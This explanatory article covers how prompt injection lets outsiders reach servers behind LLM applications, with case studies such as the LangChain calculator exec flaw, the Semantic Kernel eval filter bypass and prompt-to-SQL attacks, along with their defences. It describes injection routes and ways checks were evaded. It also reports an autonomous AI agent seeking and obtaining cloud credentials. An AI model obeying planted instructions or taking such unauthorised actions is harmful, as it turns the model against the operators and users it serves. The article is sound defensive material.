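# How attackers can reach backend servers through a language model, and how those paths are closed

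## What connects a model's text to a server?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. By itself it cannot query a database, fetch a web page or run a command. Companies use LLMs for these jobs by adding ordinary software that reads the model's output and acts on it. Anyone who can influence the text going into the model, including an outsider, may therefore be able to influence what that software does on the servers behind it. Many of the resulting attacks exploit flaws that web developers have known about for decades.

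### One request, step by step

Suppose a concert ticket shop runs a chatbot on its website. A customer asks the chatbot what a ticket for a certain band costs.

The shop's application server, the machine that runs the website's own code, receives the message and builds a prompt around it. The prompt is all the text the model will process: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the new message and descriptions of the available tools. A tool is a function in the shop's code, in this case one that looks up an event. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that the company's software inserts the tool descriptions into the system message, so they reach the model as text.

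The application sends the prompt to an inference server, the software that loads a model, runs it and returns its output. Because the price is not in the prompt, the model outputs a tool call, which is structured output that names the lookup function and gives the band's name as the argument. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model "never runs anything on its own". The application's code has to parse the call, find the function and run it.

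The function then queries a backend service, which returns a record with the price, the date, the venue and perhaps customer reviews. The application appends this record to the conversation and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a sentence that includes the price, and the customer's browser displays it. The loop repeats if a task needs several lookups. An agent is a program built on this loop, in which a model chooses tool calls and reads their results until a task is done.

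| Step | What passes | Who can shape it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message | The customer's question | Anyone who can open the chat window |
| Prompt | System prompt, tool descriptions, history, new message | The developer, the customer, and anyone whose text earlier lookups brought in |
| Tool call | A function name and arguments | The model, and through it anyone who wrote part of the prompt |
| Backend request | A database query or web request | The application's code, using the model's arguments |
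| Result | The event record | The shop for the price, past customers for the reviews |
| Reply | Text in the browser | The model, and through it everyone above |

The tool call is the easiest step to misjudge because it looks like internal data but may contain text chosen by a stranger. It comes from the shop's own supplier, in a neat format with the right field names. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls conform to the developer's specification, but such a specification typically guarantees only that an argument is, say, a piece of text, not that the text is harmless.

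### The machines behind the chat window

The application server usually holds the shop's secrets, such as database passwords and keys for outside services. The inference server may be in the same building or belong to another company. Some applications also let the model write code, which they run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the code from affecting the machine outside it (the host) or the network. The shop also has internal services that customers never contact directly, such as databases, administrative interfaces and billing systems.

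Where a tool runs determines which systems it can reach. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's servers. A misused client tool runs inside the shop's network, with whatever access the shop's code has there.

Programs on these machines accept network connections at numbered endpoints called ports, so a single machine can run a website on one port and a database on another. A program can also restrict itself to a loopback address, usually 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine can reach. Some developers put an administrative interface there without a password, because no outsider can connect to it.

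An outsider's computer can't connect to a service on the application server's loopback address, but the chatbot's lookup function can, because it runs on that server. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a test ticket shop with this layout. It has a public website, an administrative interface on the loopback address and a model behind an outside company's gateway.

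The most serious outcome is usually remote code execution (RCE), which lets an attacker run code of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. Its severity depends on the machine. Code running on the application server can typically read that server's files and passwords and connect to other machines on the internal network, while code in a well-built sandbox may gain the attacker very little.

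### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it to the model (direct injection) or plant it where the model will read it later (indirect injection), such as in a web page, an email or one of the ticket shop's reviews.

A direct attacker needs access to the chat, and the resulting tool calls run in the attacker's own session. An indirect attacker may not need access to the application, because the model can read the attacker's text while answering another user's question. The tool calls then run in that user's session, with that user's permissions.

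Definitions of prompt injection vary, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for text from a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. A wider definition that includes the user's own text is more useful for attacks on servers, because a stranger typing into a public chatbot is also an outsider to the server.

David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the first full statement of the indirect form a year later, in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They pointed out that applications had begun to retrieve outside text and put it into prompts, so the attacker need not be the person prompting the model, as earlier work had assumed. They compared processing such text to executing arbitrary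 code. In the delivery routes they described, an attacker can publish a page for a search to retrieve, send an email that an assistant will process, or trick users into pasting the text themselves. A short injection can also make the model fetch a longer one.

"Not What You've Signed Up For" (2023) demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on applications built for the study. It also noted that models act as intermediaries to other programming interfaces, which could let an attacker intrude into the systems behind those interfaces. At the time, this second risk was largely a forecast about future systems running with little oversight.

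The planted text has since become harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (manipulating people with plausible stories) more than direct orders to ignore earlier instructions.

### Why instructions and data run together

Older technologies had the same problem and solved it. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how Signaling System 7, a redesign that became standard in the 1980s, fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases have an equivalent in SQL injection, where an attacker enters text that the database reads as part of a command in SQL, its query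 language. A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the user's value apart from the command, so the database never interprets the value as an instruction.

A language model receives all its input through one channel. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, describes how an application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a label such as system, user or assistant. A template then converts the list into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, with special tokens marking where each message begins. The model continues that sequence. It learned in training what the markers usually mean, but no mechanism enforces their meaning the way a database engine enforces a parameter.

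In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the markers matter in practice. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which role's markers surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the trace that the markers leave. The researchers then relabelled real user messages as tool output. If the markers determined how the model represented a message's role, the classifier should have identified these messages as tool output. Across four models, it still gave "user" a probability of 76–88%, and "tool" never more than 20%.

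Attacks succeeded more often when this misreading was stronger. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file by planting a command in a web page, keeping the command the same but varying the text around it. The attack worked 2% of the time in the group where the command registered as least user-like, and 70% in the group where it registered as most user-like. The four models they probed are of moderate size (20 to 120 billion parameters), so the exact figures may not carry over to the largest commercial models.

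Developers train models to rank instructions by where they come from. OpenAI calls its ranking the Chain of Command. This training makes a model more likely to follow the higher-ranked instruction but doesn't guarantee it, and the effect can fade over a long conversation. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) gave Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT model a system prompt requiring English only, followed later by a request for an answer in French. With one unrelated exchange inserted, the model followed the system prompt in 61.7% of cases, and with eight it never did. Yet the same model detected the conflict with nearly perfect accuracy when that was all it was asked to do.

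Better labels would not solve the problem either, because a message "is not inherently an instruction or data", Kariyappa and Suh argue. Their example is an email asking when a product will be released. An assistant asked to summarize the inbox only has to report the question, but one told to answer new mail has to act on it, which it could not do if it took no direction at all from strangers' text.

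Some researchers have tried to build the separation into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the numerical representation of every data token, so the same word has one representation as an instruction and another as data. An attacker cannot imitate that signal by choosing different words. But the model still has to learn not to follow instructions marked as data, and someone has to decide in advance which text counts as data, which is difficult in cases like the email example. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection was, and advises designers to limit the damage it can do.

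### Sources, sinks and the confused deputy

If the model cannot block an attack, the code on either side of it has to. Security engineers call the place where attacker-influenced data enters a program a source. A sink is an operation that does harm if such data reaches it, such as running code. The documentation of the code scanner Semgrep describes a search for paths from a source to a sink along which no step sanitizes the data by transforming or checking it. In the ticket shop, the chat box and the reviews are sources. The database query and the outgoing web request are sinks, and so is the page that displays the reply, if it treats the model's text as web code.

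The model sits between the two. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, describe three ways in which it can take part:

- It generates something that another program executes, such as code or a database query.
- It selects a tool or fills in the tool's arguments.
- Its output goes to a program that parses or displays it unsafely.

An LLM-in-the-loop flaw is one that an attacker can exploit only with a model's participation. This excludes many bugs in AI software. For example, a library might run code hidden in a malicious model file while loading it, but the damage occurs before the model has produced any text.

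In most web attacks of this kind, the model carries the attacker's influence to a component that already accepted input with too few checks. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian stress that the model does not create this weakness. Microsoft wrote in a May 2026 post on agent frameworks that developers must therefore treat any tool parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled input.

The component trusts the request because it comes from a program that is allowed to make it. A program is called a confused deputy when someone without its privileges tricks it into using them. The term dates to 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described a compiler at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also contained the company's billing file. When a user asked for debugging output and gave the billing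 file's name as the destination, the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy argued that this happened because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not keep them apart. Hardy's preferred solution was to use capabilities, objects that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it, so that a user could not gain access to a file by supplying only its name.

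The ticket shop's lookup function is in much the same position as the compiler. The customer supplies the target through the model, and the server supplies the network position and the credentials. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because programmers cannot fully repair the way it weighs instructions, as they could repair a compiler. Hardy's remedy still applies to the code around the model. If the lookup function runs with only the customer's own rights, a misled model can do little harm through it.

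### Three conditions

An attack on a server through a model's output needs all of the following:

1. The attacker influences what the model reads.
2. The model's output reaches a sink.
3. Nothing in between checks it adequately.

Influence is broader than prompt injection. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe how a false record in an assistant's memory, such as a wrong payment address, could affect its later actions even though the record contains no instructions.

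Whether the output reaches a sink depends heavily on how the developer designed the tool. A lookup function that accepts a complete web address lets the model, and so possibly an attacker, choose where the request goes. The model has little control over the destination if the function instead accepts an event number and builds the address itself. OpenAI's developer guide recommends that applications not ask the model for arguments the code already has. The guide recommends this to make tools work well, but it also removes values that an attacker could have changed.

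An adequate check is code that examines the value before the sink uses it and rejects anything the current user isn't allowed to request. A line in the system prompt forbidding internal addresses is not an adequate check, because it is just more text in the same sequence the attacker is writing into.

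## How common are these flaws, and are they used in real attacks?

Public vulnerability databases contain dozens of flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a language model. These are a small share of the flaws reported in AI software, but about half have the highest severity rating. There is much less evidence that criminals use them to break into companies' servers. People plant instructions for models all over the web, but most are crude. Researchers have also run harmless code inside large companies through coding agents.

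### Counting the reported flaws

A reported flaw in widely used software usually gets a CVE, a public identifier for a known vulnerability. Ma and colleagues used such records to build LiLCVE, a dataset of flaws disclosed between 2023 and 2025. They searched three public databases for the names of 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people to find bugs in AI software. After removing duplicates, they had 2,888 vulnerabilities.

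The records don't reliably show whether an attack needs a model, so five security researchers checked by hand. They traced each flaw's path from source to sink and judged whether a model was a necessary step. Each researcher labelled every flaw independently before the group discussed disagreements. They judged 2,772 of the flaws to be unrelated to language models. In 41 of the remaining 116, they found that the attack needs a model.

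That is 1.4% of the total. Ma and colleagues also cite an earlier dataset of flaws in AI software, in which a model was necessary in only 11 of 1,229 cases. Both shares are low partly because the totals cover a broad range of software. Huntr's list includes deep learning frameworks and basic computing libraries, many of which never handle a language model's output. Among the 116 relevant flaws, the share is about a third.

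Ma and colleagues sorted the 41 by what happens to the model's output:

| Category | Flaws | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated code | 20 | In Langroid, the model writes an expression and a data library evaluates it, which can run commands |
| Generated queries | 7 | In LlamaIndex, the model writes a database query that can create files on the server |
| Tool actions | 7 | In a document converter called Markdownify, the model supplies the arguments of a privileged tool |
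| Output rendering | 4 | In ChuanhuChatGPT, the chat page displays the model's web code without cleaning it |
| Output parsing | 3 | In vLLM, an inference server, a parser mishandles a tool call that the model wrote |

In the first two categories, which make up 27 of the 41 flaws, the application runs something the model wrote. With the rendering flaws, the code typically runs in the browser of whoever views the page, so the other 37 flaws affect servers more directly.

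A good fix is usually applied where the model's output takes effect. LlamaIndex's developers, for instance, made the database engine refuse the dangerous operation while still allowing ordinary reads. Such fixes seem hard to automate, since AI repair agents fixed only about a quarter of the 41 flaws on average.

Of the 41 flaws, 21 (51.2%) are rated critical. Ma and colleagues report that this is a larger share than among other flaws, but they give two sets of figures for the gap. In the abstract, the flaws that need a model have 15.5% more critical cases than other flaws in LLM software and 30.3% more than flaws in conventional software. In the body of the paper, the gaps are 28.8% and 35.1%. The second pair are averages over several comparison datasets, which may explain the difference, but Ma and colleagues don't reconcile the two. It seems safe to conclude only that the share is higher.

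A higher share is unsurprising, because most of these flaws let an attacker run code or commands of their choice, or do something similar, which is close to the worst thing a flaw can allow. A severity rating also describes the damage an attack could do, not how likely anyone is to try it. With only 41 flaws, rerating one would move the share by more than two percentage points.

### What the count leaves out

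LiLCVE covers reported flaws in open-source components, so it can't be used to estimate what fraction of applications are vulnerable. That would require testing a representative sample of running applications.

The gap matters because much of the risky code is private. A flaw in the ticket shop's lookup function, for example, would exist only in that company's code and would probably never receive a CVE. The 41 may also undercount flaws in the open-source components, since the researchers left out cases with too little evidence.

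LiLCVE also counts each reported flaw once, regardless of how many applications it affects. A bug in a popular library may affect thousands, while another may be in a feature that hardly anyone turns on.

Some evidence suggests that proprietary systems have similar problems. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out on proprietary agent products in 2025. The team found weaknesses much like those in open-source agents, which in some cases led to remote code execution. Two products are too few to estimate how common these flaws are, but both products had them despite stricter coding standards and formal reviews.

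None of this is evidence of real attacks. A CVE can go unexploited for years, and penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission.

### Attackers who skip the model

Attackers can exploit the other 75 relevant flaws in LiLCVE without using a model. LiteLLM, which forwards applications' requests to model providers, had a flaw that let attackers use an ordinary request parameter for server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker cannot reach. Open WebUI, a chat interface, had a flaw in its file handling that attackers could reach through ordinary requests.

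An attacker with a choice has good reason to prefer flaws like these, because a direct request to a faulty program tends to work the same way every time. A model may refuse a request, misinterpret it or reword it, and may do something different the next time.

In *Caught in the Wild*, written for the company Pillar Security, Fogel and Cohen (2026) describe some attackers making this choice. They set up a honeypot, a decoy server that records what visitors try to do to it. It imitated the gateway of Clawdbot (renamed Moltbot that month), an AI agent that people run on their own machines to manage their digital lives. The gateway is the program that connects other software to the agent.

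The real gateway had two design faults. It let anyone in if the owner had set no password or access token. It also trusted any connection from the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, which was unsafe when an owner put a reverse proxy in front of the gateway. A reverse proxy accepts connections from the internet and passes them on, and because it ran on the same machine as the gateway, every outsider's connection appeared to come from 127.0.0.1.

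Clawdbot's developers fixed both faults on January 26, 2026, three days before Fogel and Cohen published. The gateway now requires a credential by default, and it no longer treats a connection as local when an unrecognised proxy has forwarded it.

The first probes reached the decoy within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection, but the more sophisticated ones ignored the model and connected directly to the gateway. They checked that it was a real Clawdbot, listed its agents and connected machines, and then asked for the chat history and the configuration. On a real installation, the configuration contains plain-text keys for outside services. Some visitors requested an old version of the gateway's protocol, apparently hoping to find a release from before the fixes.

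A few of them knew the target less well and sent requests to run commands, which would have failed on a real Clawdbot because its gateway has no such function. Fogel and Cohen think these visitors were using a broader scanning kit that included an attack on a different product.

The sample is small. Seven internet addresses sent all the traffic, and one of them sent 67% of it. Fogel and Cohen don't give the total number of requests or the share that were prompt injections, so we can't say how often attackers prefer the direct route, only that some capable ones do. They also suggest that requests for old protocol versions mean attackers are finding unpatched machines. I would put less weight on that, since an automated scanner would send the same requests whether or not it had found any such machines.

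### Instructions planted on the web

Indirect injection is easier to count because researchers can find the text that attackers plant on public pages. Two teams have searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for such text.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the archive's October 2025 edition, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. They then checked the matches, since many come from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

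Website operators had placed 80.6% of these injections themselves, often in the technical headers that a server sends with a page and that visitors never see. Another 17.6% came from people who supply a site's content, such as those who write job postings. Only 220 injections, or 1.8%, were in comments and similar user contributions, the category that would include text an attacker planted in the ticket shop's reviews.

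The aims were mostly modest as well. In a slightly larger collection that included results from two other search services, Khodayari and colleagues counted about 4,000 injections meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to expose AI bots and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. The most common template is a request for random numbers. Trying to confuse a bot that copies articles is very different from trying to reach a database.

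The planted text also rarely worked. The researchers ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These trials measured interference with a summary, so they are weak evidence of how often an injection could trigger a harmful tool call.

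Google reported similar findings from its own search of the archive in April 2026. It found pranks and attempts to promote businesses or keep AI agents away. A few injections were designed to steal data, and some contained instructions for AI assistants to delete the files on a user's machine, though Google thought these unlikely to succeed. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

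Google saw the malicious category grow by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no absolute numbers, so the base may have been very small. In another sign of growing interest, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents through indirect prompt injection.

Both searches probably make attackers look cruder than they are. The searches started from known phrases, but OpenAI says the most effective attacks increasingly avoid such phrases and read like ordinary persuasion. Common Crawl also leaves out emails, private documents and pages behind a login, so it would not include an attack sent to one company's support inbox.

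Established companies have used the technique too. As an anti-abuse measure, Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts requesting local data and operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company said in December that it would stop.

### Code that ran inside large companies

A field test in the summer of 2026 came closer to a real break-in. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which gives AI agents a short version of the site's documentation. For a software product, the file often includes the install command. If a coding agent runs that command, it downloads whatever package a public registry holds under the name given in the command.

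Some of those names are unregistered. A company may have mistyped a package's name, renamed the package or let a web domain expire, and whoever registers the name first decides what the agent downloads. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers checked 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 of these files, 120 of which pointed to unregistered packages or domains. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives the number of files as 8,565, so one figure may be a misprint.

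The researchers, from a group called Pandex, registered some of the free names and published harmless packages that only reported back when installed. The first report arrived after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, writes that a Fortune 500 company responded within the hour and that dozens of responses followed from other large firms and startups. The packages recorded which program started each installation, and the records pointed to three coding agents: Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

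This is remote code execution on real companies' systems, and the researchers could have published a harmful package instead. But it differs from the attacks in the previous section because nobody injected anything. The instruction came from the vendor, and the researchers controlled only what the package name led to. A human developer who followed the same page would have installed the same package, so the flaw may not count as LLM-in-the-loop under Ma and colleagues' definition. The agent's contribution was to follow the instruction quickly, possibly without anyone looking at it.

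It is also unclear which systems the code could have reached. A coding agent may run on a developer's laptop or in a sandbox, not on the server behind a public website, although a laptop may hold passwords for that server. The dozens of responses also can't be turned into a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the same files and installed nothing.

The fix doesn't depend on the model. Publishers can check that every name in their documentation exists and belongs to the right owner. Companies that use coding agents can allow them to install only packages on an approved list (an allowlist).

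### Confirmed break-ins

Tom's Hardware reports that the Pandex team also found one case in which someone had already used the same trick with real malware. But finding a malicious package doesn't establish whose machines it ran on or what the attacker gained.

In some recent break-ins, AI was the attacker. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an AI agent that went looking for the cloud credentials of Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity blocked it, but related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies. These cases don't show an outsider getting in through a victim's own model just because an AI carried them out, and counting them on that basis would inflate the number of known attacks of that kind.

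The web searches, the honeypot and the field test did not document a criminal reaching a company's backend servers through its model's output, but they were not well placed to do so. The searches could detect planted text but not what happened when a model read it, and the honeypot had no real company behind it.

Victims may also have trouble detecting these attacks. In a confused deputy attack, the harmful request carries valid credentials and comes from the expected machine. The database's log would show the ticket shop's lookup function making a query, as it routinely does. To trace that query back to a stranger's review, the shop would need a record of what the model had read before it made the tool call.

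## How does a model's output become code running on the application server?

A model's output becomes running code when an application passes it to an interpreter, a program that reads text and carries out the operations written there, such as Python or a database engine. Template engines, XML parsers and functions that load saved objects also interpret text, though developers may not think of them as running anything. An interpreter processes text the same way whether a developer or a model wrote it, so the application has to keep the model's text out of any part of the input that the interpreter will execute.

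### A calculator that ran Python

In early 2023 LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models, included a component for answering arithmetic questions. Models of the time were unreliable at arithmetic but fairly good at writing code, so the component had the model translate the question into Python. It then ran that code on the machine that hosted the application. If a user asked for 37 times 12, the model would write a line multiplying the two numbers and Python would return 444.

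The component ran the model's code with `exec`, a Python function that executes any program it receives. A user who got the model to write a different program could therefore run it on the server. MITRE (2023), which runs the CVE list, recorded the flaw as CVE-2023-29374 and said it allows prompt injection attacks that can execute arbitrary code. GitHub's *LangChain vulnerable to code injection* (2023) lists its severity as 9.8 out of 10.

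Safety, a database of software vulnerabilities, lists LangChain 0.0.142 as the release with the fix. According to the security company Wiz, someone first proposed replacing `exec` with `eval`, which evaluates a single expression. That change would have helped little, because a single Python expression can do almost anything a whole program can. LangChain's developers eventually chose numexpr, a library for numerical expressions, which comes much closer to offering only what a calculator needs.

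### A hotel search that ran Python

Three years later, `eval` was the sink in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. This case is less obvious than the calculator because the model was asked only to supply the name of a city, not to write code.

Microsoft demonstrated the flaw, CVE-2026-26030, with a small hotel-finding agent. The agent kept its hotel records in the framework's In-Memory Vector Store, a searchable collection held in the application's own memory. The model had one tool, a search function that takes a city. A request for hotels in Paris goes through these steps:

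1. The model outputs a tool call that names the search function and gives "Paris" as the city.
2. The framework pastes that value into a line of Python, producing `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`.
3. Python's `eval` turns the line into a working function. (`lambda` is Python's notation for a short function without a name. This one takes a record, `x`, and tests whether its city is Paris.)
4. The framework applies the function to the hotel records and keeps the ones that match.
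5. It ranks those by how closely their meaning matches the request, and the model writes a reply from the results.

In the second step, only a pair of quotation marks separates the city value from the surrounding program. If the value contains a quotation mark, Python may end the string there and read what follows as part of the function. Any code in that part then runs with all the permissions of the agent's process.

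The tool call would still pass a format check, since the city is still text. The attacker only needs to get the model to pass on a certain text as the city, and doesn't need access to the framework or the server. In Microsoft's demonstration, a single prompt opened the Windows calculator on the machine running the agent. An attacker could have used the same access to read the agent's passwords or install other software.

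The framework could have avoided the problem by comparing each record's city with a stored value, using a function that a developer had written in advance. A city name containing code would then have matched no hotels.

### Why three checks did not stop it

The framework's developers had anticipated that a filter might contain harmful code. Before evaluating the line, their software parsed it into an abstract syntax tree, which represents every operation, name and value in the code as a separate node. It then applied three protections, but Microsoft's researchers bypassed them all with one attack.

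One check rejected anything that wasn't a `lambda`. This ruled out import statements and class definitions, but the check tested only the code's outer form. The body of a `lambda` can contain a wide range of expressions, including calls to other functions, so a harmful line could have the same outer form as the hotel filter and pass this check.

Another check searched the tree for blocklisted names, such as those of functions that execute code or open files. This would work only if the developers listed every name that could lead to harm, which is unrealistic in Python because a program can usually reach the same operation in several ways and can look things up while it runs. The researchers found a route that used names missing from the list.

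The third protection removed Python's built-in functions before evaluating the line. But this took away only the usual names for certain operations. Code could still reach powerful functions through the rest of the running Python process, without using any built-ins.

All three protections were designed to recognise or obstruct particular ways of writing harmful code. None of them isolated the code, so a line that got through ran as ordinary Python inside the agent's process.

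### The four-part fix

Version 1.39.4 of the Python package mostly works the other way round, by listing what a filter may contain. Microsoft describes four layers:

- The filter may use only certain kinds of node, such as comparisons, arithmetic, fixed values and logical operators like "and" and "or".
- It may call only functions on a list of safe ones.
- The only name that may stand by itself is the function's own parameter, `x` in the hotel example, so the filter can't refer directly to other parts of the program.
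- A blocklist covers attributes that lead from an ordinary value into Python's internals.

The last layer is still a blocklist and may have gaps, but an attacker who finds one must also build the attack entirely from permitted nodes and functions. If a later version of Python adds a new kind of expression, the old checks might let it through, while the new ones reject it until someone adds it to the list of permitted nodes.

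The repaired framework still evaluates a line of Python, so its safety depends on the lists being correct. The official workaround for developers who couldn't upgrade was to avoid the in-memory store in production.

An agent was exposed if it ran an older version of the Python package, had a search tool backed by the in-memory store with default settings, and read text that an attacker could influence. The public CVE record, GitHub's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. In a March advisory, Microsoft (2026) gave it 9.9 but rated exploitation unlikely and knew of no attacks. The number of companies that used the in-memory store for a public service is unknown.

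The same advisory describes a way to exploit the flaw without a model. If an application lets users submit filter text, an attacker can put the code there directly. Whether CVE-2026-26030 is an LLM-in-the-loop flaw therefore depends on the application.

Upgrading fixes the vulnerability but doesn't show whether someone exploited it earlier. Microsoft advises companies to work out when they ran a vulnerable version and check that period for unexpected programs started by the agent or unusual outgoing connections. A company that finds any should replace every password and key the agent could reach. The same researchers also found CVE-2026-25592 in the framework's .NET version, where a file-transfer function let the model write files outside a sandbox.

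### When the model writes the database query

In the hotel search, the model filled a gap in code that the developers had written. In many chatbots that answer questions from a database, the model has much more control because it writes the entire SQL query. *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) examines what attackers can do with this design.

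They built a test job site with a LangChain chatbot. Suppose a user asks for the five best-paid jobs in London. LangChain puts the question into a prompt along with the names of the database's tables and columns, and the model writes a query like this:

```
SELECT title, salary FROM job_postings
WHERE location = 'London'
ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT 5
```

LangChain extracts the query from the model's output and runs it. The call that runs the query is the sink. LangChain then adds the results to the prompt, and the model turns them into a sentence.

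The chatbot's database connection had permission to do anything, so the model was the only safeguard. With LangChain's standard prompt, Pedro and colleagues could delete a table, change another user's details or list everyone's contact information by asking the chatbot. They didn't need to know SQL for most of this, since the model translated plain English into a working query. Each attack worked in all 20 attempts with OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

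The researchers then added rules to the prompt. One prohibited changes to the data, and another required the model to return only the current user's records. The rules stopped some simple requests, but for each rule the researchers found another wording that worked every time.

An attacker could also plant instructions in a job posting. When another user asked the chatbot about the available jobs, it read the posting, changed a third person's email address in the database and then answered the question without mentioning the change. With control of the email address, the attacker could take over that person's account through password recovery. This attack needed a version of the chatbot that could run several queries for one question.

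Pedro and colleagues tested whether real software had the same problem by installing five open-source applications on their own machines and hiring two security analysts to attack them. Each analyst had up to three hours per application. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 applicable combinations of application, model and attack. This total somewhat overstates the danger, because nine of the successes only made the chatbot give a false answer.

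Two applications avoided some attacks through limits in their code. Dataherald rejected every query that would change data, so the analysts could only manipulate its answers. Na2SQL ran exactly one query per question, which ruled out the attack on the email address.

These experiments used models from 2023, so their success rates probably don't apply to current models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models in 2026 without success, though they didn't try to improve the prompts. But a model that resists known prompts may still be vulnerable to new ones. The first version of *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) reported that the email attack failed against GPT-4, but the 2025 version reported that it worked.

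The permissions of the database connection determine what an attacker can do. Usually the attacker can read, change or delete data, but needs a further step to run code on the server. However, some database engines can also start programs, or write files as in the LlamaIndex flaw mentioned earlier.

Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) write in *Words Become SQL* that public reports of customers' databases being destroyed this way remain rare. They suggest this is because companies disclose little and the technology is still new. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence that such attacks are happening unnoticed.

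### Why prepared statements do not help

The standard defence against SQL injection is a prepared statement, the usual form of the parameterised query described earlier. The developer writes the query with a placeholder for each value, such as `WHERE location = ?`, and the database parses the query before it receives the values.

A prepared statement keeps the values in a query from changing its structure. When the model writes the whole query, an attacker can influence the structure itself, so preparing the statement gives no protection. The database would parse the attacker's command in advance and then run it.

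Tools that detect SQL injection have the same difficulty. They typically look for a value that has broken out of its place in a query, as the city did in the hotel filter. A generated query that deletes a table is well-formed SQL, and no value in it has broken out of its place. Pedro and colleagues considered such tools for their defences and rejected them for this reason.

The 2025 study's first recommendation is that developers stop letting the model write SQL, which makes prepared statements useful again. The ticket shop, for example, could write a fixed query that finds events by city and date, and let the model supply only those two values. The chatbot could then answer only the kinds of question the shop had planned for. The shop would still need to check permissions, because a prepared statement that looks up orders by number will return an order even if it belongs to another customer.

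Some products exist to answer questions that nobody planned for, so they need generated queries. For these, Pedro and colleagues tested or discussed several ways to limit the damage:

| Defence | How it works | What it leaves open | Added time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only database account | The database rejects any change the chatbot attempts | Reading other users' records | Negligible |
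| Query checking | Code parses each query and passes only those that read data | Reading other users' records | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Query rewriting | Code limits sensitive tables to the current user's rows | Changes to data, and any table the developer forgot to list | 1.87 milliseconds |
| Preloading | The application puts the user's own data in the prompt, so the model needs fewer queries | Cases with too much data for a prompt | Depends on the amount of data |
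| Guard model | A second model inspects query results before the first one reads them | Attacks the second model misses | About 0.43 seconds |

Query rewriting is the least familiar of these. Suppose the user with ID 5 gets the model to request every email address in the users table. Before running the query, the application replaces the table with a smaller one:

```
SELECT email FROM
(SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS own_rows
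```

The inner query selects the current user's row, and the model's request applies only to that row, so the attacker gets back their own address. This works only if the application takes the ID from the user's login, since an ID from the conversation could be false.

The guard model caught 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts, but this is weak evidence that it would stop determined attackers. The researchers used a model to expand a smaller set of prompts into these 1,120, so many were probably variations on the same attacks. An attacker who knows about the guard can also write text to try to fool it, which is why Pedro and colleagues called it a partial mitigation in 2023.

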